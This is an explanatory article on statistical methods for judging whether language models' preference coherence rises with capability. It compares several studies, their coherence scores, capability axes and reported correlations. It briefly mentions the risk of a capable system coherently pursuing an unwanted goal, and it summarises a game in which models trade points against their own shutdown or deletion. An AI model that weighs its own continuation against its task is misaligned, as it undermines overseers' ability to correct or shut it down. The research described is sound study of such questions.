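# Do Language Models Become More Coherent as They Become More Capable? The Statistics of Comparing Models

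## What does it mean to say that coherence rises or falls with capability?

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of writing to produce text. Researchers call a model coherent when its choices and answers in different cases agree with one another. They have asked whether models are coherent, and whether coherence changes as models become more capable, meaning better at tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. The answer affects what kind of failure to expect from advanced systems. A capable system could pursue an unwanted goal steadily for a long time if its preferences were coherent. Otherwise, its failures would be more like those of faulty machinery.

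Published studies disagree about whether coherence grows with capability. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) finds no such growth, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several settings, errors become less consistent as capability grows. All three look for a cross-model trend, which is an association between a coherence score and a measure of capability across a set of different models.

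### From many answers to one point

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of how such a trend comes about. The researchers showed each of 20 models two questions at a time and told it to pick the one it preferred to answer, then answer it. They divided 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, and each model chose between every pair within a group. Each group contained 45 pairs and 120 triples of questions, so each model made 900 choices, covering 2,400 triples. A model's coherence score was the share of triples in which its three choices contradicted one another.

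Wang and colleagues then gave each model a capability value from the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark (standard test) scores that the company Artificial Analysis publishes. Their models scored from 12 to 57. Capability values go on the horizontal axis of a plot, called the capability axis. Other researchers use a single exam score, the computing power that went into training, the release date, or the parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside the model). Each model becomes one point on the plot, and the researchers fit a line through the points or compute a correlation.

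So 18,000 choices are reduced to 20 points. The reduction can be much larger. Ajayi and colleagues made about 420,000 calls for one full run of their main test, and that run produces one score for one configuration, meaning one model with one setting, such as reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) on or off. They compare 16 configurations, some of which share the same model.

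The claim that coherence rises or falls with capability is about models, so the model is the unit of analysis. A million queries to 20 models still give only 20 data points. Similarly, a doctor who measures the blood pressure of 20 patients a thousand times each will know those 20 pressures very precisely, but will still have only 20 patients to show whether blood pressure rises with age.

A little arithmetic shows how much the extra queries buy. The scatter of the points around the line has two sources:

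variance around the line = variance between models + (noise per query ÷ number of queries)

The formula treats queries as independent, and adding queries shrinks only its last term. Suppose models of equal capability truly differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and measurement noise adds a standard deviation of 1 point. The total standard deviation is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16 points. Four times as many queries would halve the noise and reduce the total to √(9 + 0.25), or about 3.04 points, a reduction of roughly 4 per cent. Doubling the number of models would reduce the uncertainty of the line by about 29 per cent, if the new models were independent of the old ones and covered the same range. Treating the 18,000 choices as 18,000 independent pieces of evidence about capability would therefore give an uncertainty that is much too small.

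### Four coherence scores

**Cycle probability** is the share of sampled triples of options in which a model's preferences form a cycle. For example, if a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak, no ranking of the three can match its preferences. Five options contain ten triples, so one cyclic triple among them gives a cycle probability of 10 per cent.

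A respondent who flips a fair coin for every comparison would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples on average, which is the benchmark for pure chance. The three comparisons in a triple have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the same with every result reversed. In the other six, one option beats both of the others. A model that always picks the first option listed has the same expected rate if the researchers ask about each pair once and randomise the order of the two options, because each result is then random too.

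Random choices also score close to the worst possible when there are many options. With 500 options and one result for every pair, at most about 25.2 per cent of triples can be cyclic, and random choices average 25 per cent. A cycle probability of 5 per cent is therefore a fifth of the way from perfect order to randomness, which is much less impressive than "95 per cent consistent" suggests.

A cycle can also arise from consistent rankings when researchers pool repeated answers, as they often do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses this problem. For example, a model might answer a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but the pooled answers favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one.

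**Utility-model accuracy** is the share of a model's choices that a utility function predicts correctly. The function assigns a number to every option and predicts that the model will choose the option with the larger number. Researchers fit the numbers to some of the model's choices and measure accuracy on the rest. For example, if a model picks A over B and B over C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices and predict that it will pick A over C. The expected accuracy for a model that chooses at random is about 50 per cent.

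Mazeika and colleagues allow for some wobble in the choices. In their version, a Thurstonian model, the utility of each option follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means lie 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The accuracy score keeps only the favourite: a prediction of 84 per cent and one of 51 per cent count alike.

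**Strict monotonicity** tests the principle that making an option better should never make it less popular. Ajayi and colleagues took a statement describing an outcome and had another model write three weaker and three stronger versions. For example, a drug might ease a disease in one version, halt it in a stronger one, and cure it in a stronger one still. The researchers compared each of the seven versions with the same outside statement 20 times. A model passes if it chooses them 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 times, from weakest to strongest. If it chose the fifth version only 9 times, it would fail, because the fifth did worse than the fourth. A single drop fails the whole series, but equal counts are allowed. With 100 sets of versions and 30 outside statements, each configuration produces 3,000 series, and strict monotonicity is the share that pass.

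**Error-incoherence.** This score concerns mistakes, so it needs tasks with a right answer. Hägele and colleagues give a model the same task many times and split its total error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average result and the right one. Variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average. The total error equals squared bias plus variance, and error-incoherence is variance divided by the total, so it runs from 0 (the model errs the same way every time) to 1 (its errors have no consistent direction). For a single pass-or-fail software test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the sums come out like this:

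| Passes in ten runs | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model with nine passes is the most reliable of the three, but it also has the highest error-incoherence. This is possible because error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, regardless of how many it makes. Hägele and colleagues say that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence at the same time.

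Greater coherence means lower scores for cycle probability and error-incoherence, but higher scores for utility-model accuracy and strict monotonicity. A falling line on a graph can therefore mean that coherence is rising or falling, depending on which score is plotted.

### Reading the line

Suppose five models have capability values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and cycle probabilities of 12, 9, 8, 4 and 2 per cent, respectively.

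The slope is the steepness of the best-fitting line. Here it is −0.25, so each extra point of capability goes with a cycle rate a quarter of a percentage point lower. The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 (exactly on a falling line) through 0 (no linear association) to +1 (exactly on a rising one). Here r is −0.99. The Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values, so only the order matters. Ranking these five models by cycle rate exactly reverses their ranking by capability, so ρ is −1.

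If the weakest model had a cycle probability of 24 per cent instead of 12, the slope would nearly double, to −0.49, and r would weaken to −0.90, but ρ would stay at −1 because the order wouldn't change. One unusual model at the end of the range can therefore change the slope a lot without affecting the rank correlation. Wang and colleagues report both correlations and consider Pearson's more informative because it takes the size of the differences into account.

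A confidence interval measures how uncertain an estimate is. For the original five models, the usual 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from −0.32 to −0.18. If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of models from the same pool and computed an interval from each, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the slope of the whole pool.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong if capability and coherence were unrelated. There are 120 ways to assign five scores to five models. One puts the scores in perfect falling order and another puts them in perfect rising order, so the p-value for this rank correlation is 2/120, or about 0.017. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the trend is due to chance, and it doesn't measure how steep the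 trend is.

When there are only a few models, a large p-value is weak evidence of no trend. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even a perfect ordering gives a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or about 0.083, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Standard calculations of intervals and p-values also assume that the models are independent draws from a wider pool. This assumption is doubtful because models often share a maker, training data or a design.

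### Three claims from one plot

Authors and readers use the same plot to support claims of very different strength.

The most modest claim is the descriptive one that, among the models in this sample, the more capable ones have better coherence scores. It requires little more than a reliable coherence score and a sensible capability value for each model. Extending the claim to untested models also requires a sample that represents them and enough independent models to estimate the trend precisely. Confidence intervals and p-values are useful for this broader claim.

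A stronger, causal claim is that enlarging a given model would raise its coherence score. Phrases such as "as models scale" can suggest this. Mazeika and colleagues write "As LLMs grow in scale" (an LLM is a large language model), but they compared 23 separate models, and their main plots position these by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Two models that differ in size usually also differ in training data, in the training that turns them into assistants, and in release date, and any of these could affect coherence. Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to call any of their capability measures the cause of their trends.

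The right way to test the causal claim is to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, hold everything else fixed, and repeat the training at each size to see how much the results vary by chance. Hägele and colleagues did something close to this with small models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters that all learned the same artificial task. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on commercial models. The nearest substitute is to compare models within a family, a set of models in several sizes from one organisation with a common design and training recipe. Even models in the same family may not be independent, since developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a practice called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues note that distillation makes the causal effect of scale hard to investigate, because a small model's coherence may come from the larger model it was trained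 to imitate.

The claim can also be a forecast that future models will continue the trend. Hägele and colleagues, for example, predict that more capable systems will fail in more incoherent ways as they take on harder tasks. A forecast can be accurate without identifying a cause, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. Even if size does affect coherence, the forecast can still fail if developers change their methods. A forecast does need a track record, so researchers have to write down the predicted scores before new models come out, then test those models and compare the results, preferably over more than one generation.

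The straight line fitted to the five invented models predicts a cycle probability of −0.5 per cent at a capability of 60, which is impossible. The real relation would have to bend somewhere before that, but we cannot tell where from five models with capabilities between 10 and 50.

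## What have the main studies compared, and what did they report?

Most of the argument over whether preferences become more coherent with capability rests on three studies. Mazeika and colleagues released theirs in February 2025 and later published it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Ajayi and colleagues disputed its conclusion in June 2026. In August 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that they had confirmed it with newer models and a different kind of choice. (Hägele and colleagues' results concern errors, so they don't bear directly on preferences.)

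The three teams tested mostly different models, gave them different options to choose between, and scored the choices differently. All three could therefore have reported their data correctly and still reached opposite conclusions.

### The models and the capability axis

Mazeika and colleagues say they collected preferences from 18 open models, which anyone can download, and five proprietary ones. But their appendix lists 28 open models and five proprietary ones for "most experiments". It doesn't show which models were included in each plot, so the number of points behind each trend is uncertain by as many as ten.

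The 33 models come from seven vendors, but Alibaba and Meta supplied 23 of them. Alibaba supplied 14 Qwen models, in two generations of seven sizes each, and Meta supplied nine Llama models. The other ten are three OpenAI models, three Gemma models from Google, two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, and one model each from Anthropic and xAI.

Wang and colleagues spread their 20 models more evenly, over ten vendors. Four each came from Anthropic and OpenAI, three from Google, two each from Meta and DeepSeek, and one each from Mistral, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The team used the Intelligence Index because many of these models score too close to the top on MMLU to be told apart. Llama 3.1 8B scores lowest on the index, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the highest score.

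Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations of only ten models, because they ran six both with and without reasoning. OpenAI made three of the ten, Z.ai and Mistral two each, and Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta one each. One of the Z.ai models, GLM-4.5 Base, is a base model, which means it has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained further to act as an assistant. The team didn't assign capability values to the models. To make their argument about capability, they compare the sizes of GPT-5.4 and point to small models that score about as well as much stronger ones.

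Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that all three teams tested. Wang and colleagues tested only one other model that Mazeika and colleagues did (Llama 3.3 70B) and two others that Ajayi and colleagues did (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6). The confirmation that Wang and colleagues report therefore comes from new models, which makes it more informative than a repeat on the old ones. But it is hard to find out why the studies disagree, because so few models were tested in more than one of them.

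### The choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short statements, ranging from "You receive $10" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two statements at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so the team sampled. They started with random pairs and fitted a utility to every statement. Then they added pairs of statements that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted the utilities. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also showed the two options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent.

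Nothing happens to a model after it picks the ten dollars or the asteroid. Economists call such answers stated preferences, and they often differ from what people actually do. Wang and colleagues wanted revealed preferences, so they had the models answer the questions they picked. They took 180 of their 200 questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, covering nine types such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 are "leisure" questions, which the team derived by working backwards from the essays that models produce when they may write about anything.

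In a separate experiment, their models chose between work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic jobs from 44 occupations. The team used 180 tasks from nine industry sectors, which gave 720 choices and 1,680 triples per model. To save money, they cut each answer off after 300 tokens (word fragments), but the models weren't told this when they chose.

Wang and colleagues asked about each pair only once and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that tends to pick the first option can produce cycles in their data. Mazeika and colleagues' pooling guards against this.

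Ajayi and colleagues started from Mazeika and colleagues' statements, of which they count 510, and looked for ones that they could make better or worse by degrees. This ruled out books and jobs, for example, and statements that vary only in an amount of money. The 181 remaining candidates yielded 146 series of seven versions, which the team calls ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the extra versions. GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders in three ways:

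- It had to prefer the better version in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons between steps, and 123 ladders passed.
- It judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and the team kept 124 ladders.
- It had to put the seven shuffled versions back in exactly the right order, which it managed for 109 ladders.

One hundred ladders survived all three tests, but the check on the intended property was lenient. Only nine ladders passed it outright, 22 failed, and the team kept the other 115, whose results were inconclusive. Some apparent incoherence could therefore come from badly made steps, and Ajayi and colleagues accept that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart. However, the tested models agreed with the intended order in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons between steps, so they could usually tell which version was better.

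The mix of subjects also affects the score. Twenty-nine of the 100 ladders concern American politics, and only one concerns religion. When models answered without reasoning, their average pass rate ranged from 38 per cent on personal freedom to 68 per cent on life and species. The hardest subjects also vary from model to model, so a different mix could change their ranking.

### Results from Mazeika and colleagues

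Mazeika and colleagues report that cycle probability falls sharply as MMLU accuracy rises, to below 1 per cent for the largest models, less than a twenty-fifth of the rate for random choices. Utility-model accuracy rises steadily with MMLU accuracy, and so does the average confidence with which models prefer one option to the other. The team plots and describes these trends but gives no p-values or confidence intervals in the discussion.

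The researchers do report a correlation for a test involving gambles. An agent that follows expected utility theory assigns a gamble the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of an outcome with utility 4 or one with utility 0 should have utility 2. The researchers also used gambles with no stated probabilities, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election, whose value depends on which candidate might win. They measured the gap between the utility a model gave to each gamble and the weighted average for its outcomes. The gap tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU accuracy, with a correlation of −0.676.

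If that plot contains 23 independent models, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of about −0.85 to −0.37. The correlation could be very strong or fairly modest, but chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because some vendors supplied several of the models.

Several more of their measures also improve as models become more capable. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model chose the option with the highest utility for it. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. These results support the view that the fitted utilities describe something real about a model's behaviour. They are weaker as further evidence for the trend, because each measure was tested on the same models. If the stronger models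 share some feature other than capability that makes them coherent, that feature could produce all of these trends.

The team also tested whether utilities change when the questions are presented differently. They translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the utilities stayed much the same. The detailed comparisons use GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from one vendor. These results make it less likely that the two models' scores depend on the particular wording used, but they can't show that the trend across models would hold under the same changes.

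### Results from Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the Intelligence Index and the logarithm of cycle probability on the Quora questions. The rank correlation was −0.65, and both p-values were below 0.01. A linear fit on the index therefore explains about 45 per cent of the variance in log cycle probability. For 20 independent models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.67 correlation would be about −0.86 to −0.32.

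They also measured preference strength. From each model's choices they estimated the probability, p, that it would choose one option over the other once they had removed its habit of favouring a position. Strength is the average distance of these probabilities from an even split:

strength = average of |p − 0.5| over all the pairs tested

A model with a 90 per cent chance of choosing its favourite in every pair has a strength of 0.4, and a model that is indifferent in every pair has a strength of 0. On the Quora questions, strength rose with the index, with a correlation of 0.51 (p = 0.02) and a rank correlation of 0.52. The interval for the 0.51 correlation is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.78. On the GDPval tasks, the correlation was 0.55 and the rank correlation was 0.60.

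Wang and colleagues' p-value for the rank correlation of 0.52 looks too small. They report a value below 0.01, but the standard two-sided calculation for 20 models gives about 0.02. Both values are below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The trends in cycles and strength are closely connected, because the team recorded only one choice per pair. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C but chooses the higher-ranked option only 60 per cent of the time in each pair. Its single choices will form a cycle with probability

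0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

This is almost the same as the 25 per cent expected by chance, even though the model has a consistent underlying ranking. If it chose the higher-ranked option 90 per cent of the time, the figure would drop to 9 per cent. More capable models may therefore form fewer cycles because their preferences are firmer, even if those preferences are no better ordered. Firmer preferences still matter because they make a model's choices easier to predict.

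### Results from Ajayi and colleagues

In one of Ajayi and colleagues' examples, GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose between ten minutes of human happiness and saving an alligator from death. The happiness increased in steps from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense the person had ever felt. The model chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth, so it failed strict monotonicity for this comparison.

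Strict monotonicity ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across the 16 configurations and averaged 59.5. GLM-4.5 Base scored lowest, and the team took its answers from the model's internal probabilities instead of its written replies. Without it, the lowest score was 25.3 per cent and the average was 62.8. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the ladders, although GLM-4.5-Hybrid without reasoning scored within a percentage point of it.

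Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a rise in coherence with scale. Within the GPT-5.4 family, for example, the middle size scored higher than the largest. Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0 per cent of its series and GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 58.6 per cent, although the two are at opposite ends of Wang and colleagues' capability axis. Opus 4.6, near the top of that axis, scored much higher than either, so scores neither rise nor fall steadily with capability across the models that both studies tested.

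The team rightly calls this evidence indecisive. They don't compute a correlation with a capability measure. With ten independent models, the correlation would have had to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach a p-value of 0.05, so the test could easily have missed a moderate trend. The study does show that a capable model can have a low score, which is a good reason to doubt that capability guarantees coherence.

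Strict monotonicity also counts faults that cycle probability does not. Suppose a model chooses one version over the outside statement 18 times out of 20, and a better version 17 times out of 20. The series fails, but the model prefers both versions to the outside statement by a large majority, so its majority choices contain no cycle. Low strict monotonicity is therefore compatible with the very low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues report.

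Reasoning made a clearer difference than size. Of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, five scored higher with it. The exception, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Reasoning may also account for some of the improvement that Wang and colleagues associate with capability, because the six models with the lowest Intelligence Index values in their sample all ran without reasoning, while the top six either always reason or can decide to.

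### Studies that measure coherence without a trend

Other researchers have measured how coherent models are without focusing on how coherence changes with capability. The level of coherence alone doesn't show whether it rises with capability, so a low level is compatible with a rising trend, though these findings are sometimes cited as evidence against one.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight GPT, Claude and Gemini models play a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, and its stated goal is to earn as many as possible. In most versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, whose severity ranges from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at each of the 11 levels and looked for models that gave up points as the stakes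 rose.

The researchers tested 48 combinations of a model and a consequence. Choices changed significantly with the stakes in 23 of them, but only five met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. These results are good evidence that the models rarely weigh such consequences in a graded way. They are weaker evidence of incoherence, because a model that ignores every penalty and always picks 3 would also show no trade-off, even though its choices are perfectly consistent.

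Models appear much more coherent on some measures of economic rationality. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investment portfolios. They scored transitivity, the absence of cycles, among triples of portfolios in which the model had a clear preference. The lowest score was 0.957, for Qwen 3 8B, while OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B had a perfect 1.000. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for any trend.

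The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a plainly worse third portfolio should not change how a model divides its choices between the original two. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The larger Llama model reached the top score on a different principle.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's moral choices fit a single ranking of seven principles, such as authority. It repeats the test at six levels of severity, presenting the two situations in both orders. At the four most severe levels, Llama 4's choices fitted a ranking in only one of eight sets, and they did not fit one at that same level with the order swapped. In one of the failed sets, however, only one of the 35 possible triples of principles was inconsistent with a ranking, so a cycle probability for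 that set would be below 3 per cent.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports significant violations of a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, for all of its models on all of its datasets. Under this condition, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that chose A over C only 75 per cent of the time would violate the condition without forming a cycle. Because every model failed, a pass-or-fail result can't show whether more capable models fail less badly. Finding such a trend would require measuring how large the violations are.

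Wang and colleagues also cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder, 2026) and say it found only moderate internal coherence.

### The designs side by side

The table compares the three main studies with Mikaelson and colleagues' game. The vendor count for Mazeika and colleagues comes from their list of 33 models.

| Study | Models | Vendors | Capability axis in the main results | Coherence score or related measure | Reported result | Uncertainty of the trend |
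|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 in the text, 33 in the list | 7 | MMLU accuracy | Cycle probability | Below 1% for the largest models | No p-value or interval in the discussion |
| Mazeika and colleagues | As above | 7 | MMLU accuracy | Gap from expected utility, gambles without stated probabilities | Correlation −0.676 | No p-value or interval in the discussion |
| Wang and colleagues, Quora | 20 | 10 | Intelligence Index | Log cycle probability | r = −0.67, ρ = −0.65 | p-values |
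| Wang and colleagues, Quora | 20 | 10 | Intelligence Index | Preference strength | r = 0.51, ρ = 0.52 | p-values |
| Wang and colleagues, GDPval | 20 | 10 | Intelligence Index | Preference strength | r = 0.55, ρ = 0.60 | p-values |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 10, in 16 configurations | 6 | None; informal comparison by size | Strict monotonicity | 10.1% to 80.1%, no support for a rise with scale | None; no correlation computed |
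| Mikaelson and colleagues | 8 | 3 | None | Share of model–consequence combinations with coherent trade-offs | 5 of 48 | Not applicable |

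## Does the choice of capability measure change the trend?

Exam scores, composite indices and size don't rank models in the same order, so a trend could appear with one capability measure but not another. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated their correlations with six other measures. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles on all six, but the correlation for the Quora questions ranged from −0.64 to −0.82.

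The axis also affects whether a trend can support a causal claim or a forecast, or only a description of the models tested.

### Training compute and size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers usually estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

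Developers choose the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) before training starts, so compute and size are the right axes for the causal claim that scaling a model up would make it more coherent. An exam score, like coherence, is a result of training, and nobody can raise it without changing something else about the model.

Most leading developers keep both numbers secret. Eleven of Wang and colleagues' 20 models are closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which don't disclose their size. Using size as the axis would leave at most nine models and exclude the three highest-scoring ones. Vendors do sell some closed models in several sizes, such as the GPT-5.4 models that Ajayi and colleagues compare. We can order these by size from their names, but we can't place them on the same size axis as other vendors' models.

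Size is a poor guide to capability across vendors, even where it is public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, only one point below GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. Parameter count is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion for each token, so its size on a plot changes by a factor of about 25 depending on which number the researcher uses.

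Training compute and size also don't reflect the effect of reasoning. A model has the same parameters whether reasoning is on or off, so both configurations sit at the same point on the horizontal axis, even if one does much better on tests. An axis made from test scores can separate them, as long as each score comes from the right configuration. Wang and colleagues took index values for the reasoning settings they used. For the two GPT models that turn reasoning on or off automatically, they took the scores with reasoning on.

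### A single exam

An exam such as MMLU avoids the problem of secrecy, since anyone with access to a model can give it the questions. Using MMLU scores to measure capability supports the claim that models with better marks on that exam have better coherence scores. Whether the
 claim extends to capability in general depends on how similarly other exams would rank the models.

Capability benchmarks agree moderately well on how models rank. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports an average Kendall correlation of 0.51 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.51 means they agree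 on about three pairs in four. If scores follow bell curves, this corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.70, which is close to Epoch AI's 0.73.

Epoch AI warns that its figure depends heavily on the range of models compared. Some of its benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank those two in the same order. Agreement between benchmarks tends to be lower for models released within a few months of one another, so the choice of benchmark matters more when comparing them.

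Another problem with MMLU is that many recent models score near the top, so their points stack vertically at the right-hand edge of the plot, however much their cycle rates differ. Harder exams also saturate. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from the index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it.

### Composite indices and their versions

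Composite indices combine many tests, so a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular tests partly cancel out. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), instead estimates the capability of each model together with the difficulty of each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

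Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. If α is 1 and C is two units above D, the model should score about 88 per cent. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took more than one of the tests to link them.

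An average can hide large differences between skills. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. That score is the equally weighted average of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tasks, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. If knowledge work and general tasks counted for 30 per cent each and the other two for 20 per cent each, the average would be about 28.

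Artificial Analysis changes both the weights and the tests. VentureBeat reported that the highest scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when it introduced version 4.0. Artificial Analysis said that version 4.1.1, released in August 2026, changed most models' scores by less than one point. Versions 4.2 and 4.3, both released in early September, had much larger effects. The August score below for Claude Opus 5 comes from Artificial Analysis, and those for the other two models come from Willison. The September scores are the ones Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3.

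| Model | August 2026 (v4.1.1) | September 2026 (v4.3) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

Researchers can't convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a constant, because the three models' scores fell by different amounts. The order also changed, with DeepSeek V4 Pro going from one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna in August to two points behind in September.

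OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just as the index was changing. An early summary, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, describes its performance on the index as similar to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led Sol by four points on version 4.2. The change to version 4.3 widened the lead to six points, with Astra scoring 53 and Sol 47.

Some of that lead also depends on how capability is defined. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for Sol. Avoiding hallucinations makes up 5 per cent of version 4.3 of the index, so the 41-percentage-point difference adds about two points to Astra's score. A researcher who wants to measure only problem-solving might leave that component out.

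Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later gave Astra a score of 57, the same score that Wang and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, an older model from the same vendor. Adding Astra to their plot with that score would place the two models level, and using its score from version 4.3 would place Astra lower. All the scores in a plot should therefore come from one named version. Wang and colleagues publish each model's score but don't name the version they used.

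The version of the index also affects what the capability axis measures. In version 4.3, a tenth of the index came from GDPval-AA v2, which Artificial Analysis adapted from the same OpenAI tasks that Wang and colleagues used in one of their preference experiments. Artificial Analysis's current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1 and reports GDPval-AA separately. The overlap doesn't guarantee a trend, since a model could be good at those tasks without choosing consistently between them, but a researcher who finds a trend on GDPval should check that it holds when the index excludes GDPval-AA.

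### One set of cycle rates on seven axes

The table gives the correlations that Wang and colleagues found for the Quora questions, with Spearman correlations in brackets. LMArena is a website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them, and a statistical model turns their votes into ratings. The style-controlled ratings are adjusted for features such as length and formatting.

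| Capability axis | Models | Log cycle probability | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (main analysis) | 20 | −0.67 (−0.65) | 0.51 (0.52) |
| LMArena rating | 20 | −0.70 (−0.63) | 0.76 (0.62) |
| LMArena rating, style-controlled | 20 | −0.74 (−0.69) | 0.81 (0.65) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 (−0.76) | 0.78 (0.69) |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | −0.82 (−0.82) | 0.84 (0.76) |
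| Release date | 20 | −0.69 (−0.57) | 0.62 (0.51) |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 (−0.59) | 0.55 (0.50) |

On every capability measure, cycles decrease and preference strength increases as models become more capable. Wang and colleagues ran the same check on 15 correlations in total, including those for how much models write and how they use tools. Fourteen kept their sign on all six alternative measures, and the one that didn't was close to zero to begin with.

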